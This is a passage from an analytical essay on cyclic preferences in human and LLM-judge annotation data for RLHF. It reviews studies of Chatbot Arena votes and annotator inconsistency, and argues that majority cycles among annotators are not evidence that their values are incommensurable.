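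These studies make it likely that a minority of people have stable cycles when they choose between some gambles. They do not show how common such cycles are in general, because researchers designed most of the gambles to provoke them. In the most common cycles, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, people repeatedly accept slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for much more money, which brings them back to the gamble they started with.

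Tversky's explanation was that people ignore small differences in the chance of winning. Birnbaum suspects a simpler cause, that people can't see some of these differences. The experiments often showed the chances as pie charts, and two nearly equal charts may look identical. Such a cycle would recur reliably in every session, but it would come from the limits of eyesight and would be weak evidence of what the person values.

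Something similar could happen with a series of answers about blood-pressure tablets, each slightly kinder and slightly less accurate than the one before. An annotator who doesn't notice the small losses in accuracy would prefer the kinder answer at every step, but reject the last answer when comparing it with the first.

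## Which kind of cycle has been found in RLHF data

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of either kind of cycle in people's judgments of language models' responses. As of early December 2026, no study on arXiv seems to count how often annotators' majorities form a cycle among responses to the same prompt, or to follow one annotator through complete triples of responses. The nearest human evidence comes from people's votes between models, repeated scores from the same person, and older work on related tasks. The literature also contains many cycles that no person produced, which are easy to mistake for findings about people.

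### Votes between models

The best human evidence of pooled cycles comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among three low-ranked models in these votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that Arena voters preferred GPT-4 to every other model in a selection, but that the pairwise results didn't form a complete ranking. If no two models were exactly tied, there must have been a cycle among the others.

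These cycles are between models, not responses. Each model's record is an average over voters and thousands of prompts. Averaging over prompts can produce a cycle even when a single judge is perfectly consistent, as the earlier example with nine responses showed.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a broader test on 57,477 Arena votes between 64 models. Dropping ties and any pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The paper fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these votes and used the scores to simulate the same votes 2,000 times. Compared with the simulations, the real votes had more cyclic structure than chance would explain. This was also true with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008).

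Data can have cyclic structure in this sense without containing a majority cycle. Suppose 60% of voters prefer model A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three results, and the shortfall counts as cyclic structure. The majorities still rank the models A, B, C. The paper also notes that pooling over prompts and voters could have caused the excess.

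*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that single scores can mispredict win rates even without a cycle. In 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, people chose the higher-scoring of two closely related models more often than the scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, although both models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Matching the votes between two versions of the same model requires multiplying the gap between their scores by about 1.37. This enlarges the gap without reversing it, so the higher-scoring model still wins and no majority cycle can result.

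Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that can represent cycles. These reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry scores on pairs of language models that were missing from the training data. Cycles between language models therefore seem to exist on Arena, but they matter very little for predicting which one wins.

Bakshi and colleagues warn that a failure of scores for whole models may not carry over to reward models, which score one answer to one prompt. Scores could also work for whole models but fail for single answers, since averaging over prompts could hide cycles that occur on individual prompts. Arena can't settle the matter because people judge each of its prompts only once.

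### One person's scores on different occasions

Ghafouri and colleagues provide the best evidence on how consistent individual annotators are. They identified pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

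In PRISM, one person wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the same reply each time, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Neither case is a cycle. A cycle needs three different options, while the person in PRISM gave three scores to one option.

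Unstable scores also don't have to produce cycles. Suppose an annotator is in a better mood on Tuesday and gives every response 20 points more than on Monday. All of their scores would count as inconsistent, but they would choose the same response from every pair on both days. An annotator with stable cyclic preferences, however, could give the same answers every time and appear perfectly consistent.

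Unstable scores can, however, make pairwise choices look cyclic. Someone whose score for a greeting swings between 100 and 10 could choose it over a 70-point reply on a day when they score it 100, and choose a 30-point reply over it on a day when they score it 10. If they also prefer the 70-point reply to the 30-point one, their three choices form a cycle.

The two headline percentages cover all seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, but only three of those pairs had the same meaning. In the other four, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was more harmful, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. The published figures for the other four pairs are hard to reconcile with the total. In those four pairs, 65.1% of 392 observations, or about 255, are reported to differ by 16 to 30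 points, but the reported total in that band for all seven pairs is only 240.

In PRISM, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, far more than the 19.9% rate across all pairs. This is most likely because a few fairly consistent people contributed most of the pairs. Someone who sends the same greeting ten times contributes 45 pairs, while someone who sends it twice contributes one.

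To find out why scores changed, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. They classified 25 (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. Another 14 (32%) were preferences apparently constructed on the spot. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

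These percentages don't show how common instability is, because all 44 cases came from the 136 pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Identical items that got similar scores both times were not in the sample. The other 92 inconsistent pairs were not identical, which leaves at most 591 identical pairs, so the rate of inconsistency on identical items could be anything from 7% to 100%.

Inconsistent annotators can also change what a majority appears to prefer. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A pooled cycle could presumably appear or vanish in the same way. But such filtering favors people who give higher harm ratings, since the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points higher on average. Part of that difference may come from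 the scale, because someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Same-judge triples in older work

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text and search results have already considered triples judged by a single person, though not in the context of RLHF. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed measuring an annotator's reliability by the share of their triples that are transitive. Unlike asking the same question twice, this can be done in one session. The paper illustrates the method with three made-up annotators and has no real data.

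The method shows that how often guessing produces transitive answers depends heavily on whether annotators can declare a tie. If they can't, someone who guesses is transitive 75% of the time. With ties, there are 27 possible sets of answers to a triple and only 13 are transitive, so the rate falls to 48%. Amidei suggests that this could explain why Hui and Berberich's 2017 study of search relevance concluded that strict preferences were transitive but preferences with ties were not.

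Of the 14 sets that fail when ties are possible, only two are cycles. Another six have the form "A equals B, B equals C, but A is better than C", as expected from someone who can't detect small differences. The remaining six combine one tie with two strict preferences that conflict with it. A study that reports "intransitive" answers from annotators who could declare ties may therefore have found very few cycles.

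Amidei also argues that the measure works only when annotators apply one fixed criterion, such as grammar. If the question is about overall quality, a person may judge one pair by grammar and the next by fluency, which can produce a cycle even if they are careful. RLHF annotators often get broad questions like this, so a low score could be due to the question as much as the annotator.

The paper ends with a suggestion for saving money. Once an annotator has preferred A to B and B to C, software could skip the third comparison and record that they prefer A to C. Data collected this way could not show a cycle in any single annotator's preferences.

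### Cycles that researchers built

Some of the cycles in papers on preference models are artificial. For *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made cyclic data from UltraFeedback to test a new kind of preference model. UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, which an AI system, not people, rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness.

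The construction has three steps:

1. Take three responses to the same prompt.
2. Compare each pair on one chosen quality, and change the quality between pairs. In the paper's example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty.
3. Keep the triple if the three results form a cycle, and record each result as a plain preference.

In that example, honesty alone ranks the responses C, A, B. The cycle exists only because B and C were compared on helpfulness instead. Such cycles are easy to find. If each pair were judged on a different quality and the qualities were unrelated, 25% of triples would be cyclic, the same share as when a different annotator judges each pair.

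Zhang and colleagues made four datasets this way, with 216 to 363 examples each. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can match at most two of the three preferences in a three-response cycle, or 66.7%. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles when they are present. The paper describes the results as correctly predicted human preferences, but no person made these choices.

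*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses the same construction and adds a fourth response that beats the other three on every quality. Accuracy rises in two stages, from 50% to 75% and then to 100%. Three of the six pairs involve the fourth response, and a model that has learned only these and guesses on the other three will score 75%.

Bakshi and colleagues, however, tested a small version of the model from Zhang and colleagues on real votes from Arena, and it had almost no advantage over ordinary scores. A model's success on artificial cycles is therefore a poor guide to how many cycles people produce.

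The name "Condorcet cycle" can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were performance measures, including how long a model took and how much it wrote. A subject counted as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models.

### Cycles in language-model judges

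Developers now often use language models in place of human annotators, and these judges also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order. The table shows how often the judges' preferences among three models' responses to the same instruction were not transitive.

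| Models whose responses the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First much better than second, second much better than third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First much better than second, second close to third | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First close to second, second much better than third | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Random guessing would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the responses apart and fell back on biases such as favoring the response in a particular position. Both judges are now several generations old, and the large difference between them suggests that these rates are a poor guide to current models.

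Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they compared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions. A judge can therefore give circular answers on individual prompts without producing cycles in a leaderboard. If human voters behave similarly, we couldn't tell from the scarcity of cycles on Arena whether individual voters have them.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which language models judged summaries of 30 documents. Most of the violations of transitivity came from a few documents, typically ones whose summaries differed only subtly in quality. An average rate can therefore hide that a judge is consistent on most prompts and unreliable on a few. The same could well be true of people.

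Such results can be mistaken for findings about human data. For example, *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) has a table of how often intransitivity occurs "in the Ultrafeedback dataset", but Meta's LLaMA 3 models made the judgments.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked where cycles in a language model's preferences come from. They had seven models repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items in four tasks. Two tasks had right answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life), and two did not (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit). In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

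Chawla and colleagues found that the models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed. They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single set of scores. A model's cycles may therefore come from switching between rankings that are each consistent, as the adviser does. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could produce the same results.

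Not all of these rankings reflect values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings of city populations and 41st in its main one. This seems to reflect confusion about Denver's population, which few people would call a conflict of values. A human annotator who is unsure of a fact, such as the right dose of a blood-pressure tablet, might also switch between rankings.

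The paper also includes human data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The best-fitting mixture had three rankings. The one with the most weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women, and the second (26%) favored doctors, executives and other people of high status. The data combine many people's answers, so the mixture most likely reflects disagreement between people. A pooled cycle requires such disagreement, but Chawla and colleagues don't report how many cycles the majority preferences in these data contain.

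### What alignment papers cite

Papers that propose alternatives to reward models often say that human preferences are intransitive, as if this were well established for annotators. Zhang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles, a paper by Munos and colleagues in which the cycles are hypothetical, a 1970 column on mathematical games in *Scientific American*, and a 2017 study by Agranov and Ortoleva of people who vary their choices. Liu and colleagues write that cyclic preferences also occur in real-world data, and cite a 2001 study of voters by Kurrild-Klitgaard.

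The statistics paper *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) lists RLHF among the fields that use pairwise comparisons, but takes its examples of intransitivity from Tversky and from competitive video games. It also mentions earlier applications of such tests, including studies of honey bees and gray jays.

None of this work examines annotators' judgments of model responses. It also mixes the two kinds of cycle, since Tversky studied individuals and Kurrild-Klitgaard studied an electorate. The later experiments with gambles support the claim that some people have intransitive preferences, but they are weak evidence that annotators in general do.

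### How strong the evidence is for each kind

The evidence weakly favors pooled cycles. Human votes have produced a few cycles between models, mostly among models that nobody would choose. For responses to a single prompt, the only support for pooled cycles comes from the theoretical results described earlier.

There is good evidence that individual annotators' judgments are unstable, but no direct evidence that individual annotators have settled cycles. If one annotator's RLHF data contains a cycle, it is therefore more likely to come from instability than from a settled preference, unless it recurs when the annotator judges the same pairs again. Settled cycles may well exist too, given the results with gambles, but nobody knows how often they occur with written responses.

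The lack of reported cycles doesn't show that annotators' preferences are transitive. Toyoda points out that the usual tests start by assuming transitivity, so a test that finds no violation may have had too little data. Toyoda's alternative test starts by assuming a violation and accepts transitivity only if the data rule one out. For a single triple in which 60% of the judgments on each pair favor A over B, B over C, and A over C, accepting transitivity at the 5% level takes about 105 independent judgments per pair. With three judgments per pair, even unanimous answers would fall just short of the test's threshold.

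The quickest way to get a first estimate is probably to count the cycles in DesignPref, the dataset in which twenty designers each compared every pair of app screens. If all twenty had fixed rankings and made mistakes in 10% of their answers, about 720 of their 8,000 individual triples would be cyclic. If they had guessed every time, about 2,000 would be. A count near 720 would give no reason to suspect settled cycles, while a much higher one would justify asking the designers to judge the cyclic triples again.

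## Why a pooled cycle is not evidence of incommensurability

A pooled cycle can look like a sign that the values behind it have no common measure. If a majority can't put the kindest, the most accurate and the shortest response in order, perhaps there is no order to find. But majorities can run in a circle even when every annotator has an exact rate for trading one value against another. The argument has four steps:

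1. Incommensurability is a claim about how values relate within an evaluation, namely that no common unit measures amounts of both.
2. Each annotator in a pooled cycle may have such a unit and use it to score every response.
3. If the annotators' scales differ in certain ways, their majority votes form a cycle.
4. A pooled cycle therefore doesn't show that any annotator lacks a common unit.

Chang holds that a comparison always concerns some particular respect. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but easy to compare in market value. Annotators who understand "the better response" differently are comparing responses in different respects. The majority verdicts then mix these respects, so a cycle among the verdicts need not be a cycle in any single respect.

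### Three annotators with exact scales

Suppose the three annotators agree on how kind, accurate and short each response about blood-pressure tablets is, and rate each quality from 1 to 3. In the original example, each annotator cared about only one quality. Now each cares about all three, but counts a favorite quality four times and the others once.

Annotator 1 counts kindness four times:

| Response | Kindness | Accuracy | Brevity | Total |
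|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| B | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Annotator 2 counts accuracy four times:

| Response | Kindness | Accuracy | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 | 12 |

Annotator 3 counts brevity four times:

| Response | Kindness | Accuracy | Brevity | Total |
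|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 15 |

The totals give the same three rankings as in the original example, so the majorities form the same cycle.

The totals alone would not prove that the values are commensurable, because one can write any ranking as numbers. The values are commensurable because each annotator has a rate of exchange between them. For Annotator 1, one point of kindness is worth four points of accuracy or brevity. The cycle comes entirely from the difference between the three annotators' rates.

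The annotators can produce a cycle even if they agree about values. Suppose they all give the three qualities equal weight, so that kindness and brevity together give A 5 points, B 3 and C 4. But they have different beliefs about blood-pressure medicine, so they disagree about accuracy, which they now rate from 0 to 10. The table adds each annotator's accuracy rating to the points for kindness and brevity.

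| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Annotator 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Annotator 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

The rankings and the cycle are the same again, although everyone now has the same values and the same exchange rates.

In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Mulligan asks whether political disagreements are conflicts between incommensurable values or flaws in a shared search for truth. The annotators who disagree about accuracy are like the doctors in his example, who all want to save a patient but disagree about the treatment. The annotators with different exchange rates fit neither description, because their values have a common measure and none of them need be mistaken, unless there is a correct rate that some of them have missed.

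### Comparing strength of preference between people

Someone might reply that a common measure is missing between annotators, not within each one. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so nothing could settle how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

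A pooled cycle also isn't evidence that strength of preference can't be compared between people, which is a separate claim from saying that kindness and accuracy can't be compared. Suppose the three annotators' scales are comparable, and Annotator 1 cares twice as much about the outcome as the others. Doubling that annotator's scores and adding up all three gives A 51 points, B 48 and C 45, which is a ranking with no cycle. The votes still form a cycle, because doubling a person's scores doesn't change which responses they prefer. Majority voting ignores strength of preference, so it can produce a cycle whether or not that strength can be compared between people.

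### When a cycle would count as evidence

The score tables show that a pooled cycle doesn't prove incommensurability, but it could still be weak evidence. That depends on whether a cycle is more likely if the annotators' values are incommensurable. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the cycle = odds before × P(cycle if incommensurable) / P(cycle if commensurable)

If a pooled cycle is equally likely whether or not the values are incommensurable, seeing one should not change anyone's mind. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the values were incommensurable should still think the chance is 30%.

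Pooled shares alone give no reason to think that the probabilities differ. Three other annotators might have no exchange rates. The first believes that no gain in accuracy or brevity could make up for any loss of kindness, and considers the other qualities only to break ties. The second treats accuracy this way, and the third brevity. (Chang calls this "trumping" and lists it among the things philosophers have meant by incommensurability, though she would reserve the word for the lack of a common unit.) These annotators rank the responses exactly as the annotators in the score tables do. If the three rankings are equally common in both kinds of population, a cycle is equally likely in both.

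For the same reason, the absence of a cycle doesn't show that values are commensurable. If all three annotators gave kindness absolute priority, they would all rank the responses in the order A, B, C and still have no exchange rate between kindness and accuracy.

A pooled cycle could become evidence of incommensurability if we also knew, for example, that people without exchange rates end up with more varied rankings. But we would have to study individuals to find that out.

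### Rankings that share no dimension

A pooled cycle shows that the annotators' rankings don't all fit one shared dimension, since single-peaked preferences along the same line rule out a majority cycle. It does not follow that the annotators lack a common measure.

A shared dimension puts the options in an order, but it doesn't provide a common measure of values, which would fix how much of one value makes up for losing some of another. Suppose several responses range from very kind but inaccurate to very accurate but cold. If every annotator had single-peaked preferences along this line, there would be no cycle, even if none of them could say how much accuracy a given amount of kindness is worth. The annotators in the score tables, by contrast, have exact exchange rates between values but no shared line.

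Whether people share a dimension can also change while the values stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* discusses the idea that group discussion leads people to focus on the same dimension, and polls taken before and after such discussions are consistent with this. If annotators talked over the blood-pressure responses and all came to judge mainly by accuracy, their cycle would disappear, but it would be odd to conclude that the discussion had made kindness and accuracy commensurable.

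### Ranking only where everyone agrees

In social choice theory, the Pareto dominance rule ranks one response above another only if every member of the group prefers it. Its rankings are transitive but often incomplete. In the score tables, the annotators split two to one on every pair, so the rule doesn't rank any of the three responses.

The group's ranking closely resembles incomparability. Suppose the developer raises response A's kindness from 3 to 4 and calls the new version A+. All three annotators prefer A+ to A. If A and B had been equally good for the group, A+ would be better than B. But Annotator 2 still prefers B, by 15 points to 10, so the group doesn't rank A+ above B. In the small-improvement test, philosophers use this same pattern in one person's judgments to argue that neither original option was better than the other and that the two weren't equally good.

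The group could instead declare a tie whenever its members disagree, but that doesn't work well because A would tie with B, and B with A+, although everyone prefers A+ to A.

The two gaps have different sources, though. The group has no ranking of A and B because it chose a rule that requires unanimity. Each member ranks the two without difficulty, and a majority vote would rank them too. A person who can't decide between a career in law and one in music, to use Joseph Raz's example, may have no complete rankings to combine, unless each of that person's criteria gives one, as each voter does.

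The cycle also isn't a symptom of the gap, because the unanimity rule never produces a cycle. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, then every consistent person prefers A to C. The same three annotators therefore have gaps under unanimity and a cycle under majority rule. Gaps are much easier to produce than cycles. Under unanimity, one dissenter among 100 annotators is enough to stop the group from ranking a pair, while a cycle needs narrow enough majorities and the right mix of rankings.

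### Incomparable responses and even splits

Incomparability may still cause some pooled cycles. Annotators who can't rank two responses but have to choose one may pick arbitrarily. That would split the votes about evenly, and near-even splits produce cycles by chance.

Annotators may also split because two options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. On that account, reasonable annotators could easily disagree about them.

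In such cases, the relation between the values does cause the cycle, but other things also cause cycles. The table compares five populations in which the same randomly drawn annotators judge all three pairs. Annotators who pick arbitrarily toss a coin for each pair.

| Population | Share choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A | Chance of a cycle, panel of three | Chance of a cycle, very large odd panel |
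|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the responses incomparable and picks arbitrarily | 50% each | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone finds the responses equally good and picks arbitrarily | 50% each | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone has an exact scale; all six rankings are equally common | 50% each | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Everyone has an exact scale; half rank the responses A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% each | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone has one of the three scales in the score tables, in equal numbers | 67% each | 22% | Almost 100% |

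A cycle can be evidence for or against incomparability, depending on what else we assume about the annotators. If the only alternative were random rankings, a cycle in a panel of three would favor incomparability by 4.5 to 1. But a cycle in a very large panel would count against incomparability by about 4 to 1 if the only alternative were the three scales in the score tables. A cycle never distinguishes incomparable responses from equally good ones, because the first two rows are identical.

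The fourth row is a problem for the argument from permissible preferences. Its annotators disagree on every pair, as one might expect if both preferences were permissible, but they never produce a cycle. If disagreement among reasonable people is evidence that two options are on a par, a cycle adds little to that evidence. The disagreement is also ambiguous evidence, since people disagree when some of them have the facts wrong.

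Telling these populations apart requires data on individuals. Repeated judgments would show whether people were picking arbitrarily. A small-improvement test would help separate incomparable responses from equally good ones, but only if the same person makes all the comparisons. Suppose that 50 annotators prefer A to B by 3 points on their own scales, and 50 others prefer B by 3 points. Improving A by 1 point on everyone's scale changes nobody's choice, so the vote stays at 50 to 50. An analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that the responses were incomparable, although every annotator could say exactly how much better one was.

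The table also assumes that people who can't rank two options choose at random, which may be wrong. Chang has argued that when two options are on a par, people can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. Annotators who did this would give stable answers, and their pooled choices could look just like those of people with exact scales.

### What a pooled cycle does establish

If a population's majority preferences form a cycle, no single reward function can match all of them. Each annotator in the score tables has a best response, but the group has none, because whichever response the developer picks, a majority prefers another.

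The developer therefore has to settle the disagreement by some rule, and the result can depend on which rule is used. For the invented group of 100 annotators from earlier, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks the responses B, A, C. Ranked pairs, which skips any result that would close a cycle, ranks them A, B, C. Halpern and colleagues explain that replacing split votes with the majority's verdict before training leads to a third rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win. Here each response wins one, so all three tie.

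The order of the comparisons can even change which response wins. Suppose a developer runs a knockout, in which annotators vote on two responses and the winner then faces the third. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A go first, C wins and then loses to B. Whichever response enters last wins. Arrow later defended transitivity for groups on the grounds that it prevents this kind of dependence on order.

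Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions: the rule follows unanimous preferences, no one person's preferences always prevail, and the ranking of each pair depends only on people's preferences between those two options. Pairwise majority voting meets the three conditions but sometimes gives a cycle instead of a ranking. The Bradley-Terry fit always gives a ranking, but how it ranks A and B can depend on how annotators rank C. A developer has to accept one of these drawbacks or a different one, even if every annotator's values are commensurable.

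## What a single person's cycle can show about incommensurability

A cycle in one person's comparisons, unlike a pooled cycle, could reflect how that person's own values relate to each other. The usual argument linking individual cycles to incommensurability is that someone whose values lack a common measure may be unable to rank two options. If an annotation task makes them choose anyway, they may pick arbitrarily, and arbitrary picks can form a cycle. Each of these steps is possible but not inevitable.

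### Two careers and a small improvement

The previous section applied the small-improvement test to a group of annotators. Joseph Raz applied it to one person choosing between careers in law and music. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one, but Raz thought it would not be.

Write A for the legal career, A+ for the better-paid version and B for the musical career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in this form:

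1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

A similar argument about preferences is older. Duncan Luce published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Someone who prefers A+ to A and declines to rank B against either has incomplete preferences but no cycle. A cycle can appear only when the person has to choose between B and each of the other two.

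### How forced choice turns incomparability into a cycle

Suppose an annotator compares three responses about blood-pressure tablets. Response A is warm but vague, B is precise but cold, and A+ is A with a spelling mistake corrected. The annotator always prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either of them. The screen has no "no preference" button, so the annotator in effect tosses a coin whenever B appears.

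| A or B | B or A+ | Result, given A+ over A | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ | 25% |
| A | A+ | Ranking A+, A, B | 25% |
| B | A+ | Ranking A+, B, A | 25% |
| B | B | Ranking B, A+, A | 25% |

One pass in four is cyclic, and the cycle always runs in the same direction, because the reverse cycle would require choosing A over A+. Luce and Raiffa had already remarked in 1957 that intransitive choices often occur when people force themselves to choose between incomparable options (quoted in Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*).

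Over many passes, the annotator chooses A+ over A every time, A over B half the time, and B over A+ half the time. These shares (1, 0.5 and 0.5) sum to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows, so they satisfy it. Someone who ranked the responses A+, A, B on half the passes and B, A+, A on the other half would have the same shares without a cycle in any pass. We can tell these two annotators apart only if we have a record of whole passes.

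A missing cycle doesn't refute incomparability. If an annotator picks at random when stuck, a single pass will contain no cycle 75% of the time, and ten passes will contain none 5.6% of the time. But an annotator might instead choose the more precise response whenever they are stuck, in which case they will choose B both times and never produce a cycle.

A single cycle is not strong evidence for incomparability either. Suppose the only alternative explanation is that the annotator has a fixed ranking but slips on 10% of answers, which makes 9% of passes cyclic. Someone who put the chance of incomparability at 30% should raise it to 54% after seeing one cycle, or lower it to 26% after one orderly pass. In practice there are more alternative explanations, so a cycle should usually count for less.

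Including an improved version of A, called A+, makes a cycle more informative. An annotator who finds A and B exactly equally good should always choose A+ over B, and so will produce a cycle only by mistake. With three unrelated responses, guessing between equally good ones would produce cycles as often as incommensurability would.

### From incommensurable values to incomparable options

The calculation starts from options that the annotator can't compare, but Chang stresses that incommensurable values don't always produce such options. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, gives two further conditions for incomparability. Neither value must be clearly more important than the other, and the options must differ significantly on both. For example, a society with basic liberties and enough wealth ranks above a richer society without those liberties, although no unit measures both liberty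 and wealth. Similarly, a society with much more liberty ranks above one with only trivially more equality.

Many pairs of responses fail one of these conditions. The earlier reply with the wrong dose fails the first. Two responses that are about equally accurate fail the second, so the annotator picks the kinder one. An annotator whose values have no common measure could therefore judge many pairs without having to pick arbitrarily.

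The reverse inference is safer. If a single scale measured the overall value of both A and B, their numbers would either differ or match, so the responses would be comparable. Real incomparability would therefore show that no such scale exists, but it is hard to show that a cycle came from incomparability.

### Choosing in a circle without coming to harm

Philosophers and economists often treat cyclic preferences as irrational because of the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap to a preferred option and end up with the option they started with, but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general form of the objection, in which a person pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face.

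The economist Michael Mandler argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) and *The Rationality of Choice* (2025) that circular choices need not lead to this. "Preference" can mean a judgment about what would make a person better off, or it can mean what the person chooses. These judgments can be incomplete. If the person always has to choose, their choices must be complete but can be intransitive. Mandler argues that neither incomplete judgments nor intransitive choices need harm someone who keeps what they have unless the alternative is clearly better.

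Someone may prefer A+ to A but be unable to rank B against either. If they hold A, they refuse to swap it for B but accept A+. If they hold B, they refuse to swap it for A+. A record of what they hold after each offer shows A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, which is a cycle. But no series of offers can take this person from A+ down to A, because they accept only improvements.

Someone who tosses a coin has no such protection. If they hold A+ and can swap it for B, then swap B for A, they have a 25% chance of ending up with A, and they would then pay to get back to A+. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* points out that Mandler's rule gives people who can't foresee later offers some of the benefits of planning ahead. *Choices without preferences* uses incomplete preferences to explain several habits that psychologists have treated as anomalies, such as valuing something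 more once one owns it.

Mandler's argument shows that a rational person could make circular choices, but not that any particular cycle arose this way. It also fits trading better than annotation, because annotators own neither response. Perhaps they sometimes default to whichever response they read first. An annotator who did this when they couldn't decide would produce the cycle every time A came before B and B came before A+. If both orders were reversed, the same annotator would choose B over A and A+ over B, which gives the ranking A+, B, A. They would choose A+ over A in either order, unlike someone who always clicks on the left.

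### Cycles that leave a common measure intact

The fourth annotator, who picks whichever response is better on two of three qualities, uses a rule that the mathematician Kenneth May studied in 1954. May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen gave circular answers, each time choosing the partner who was better on two of the three.

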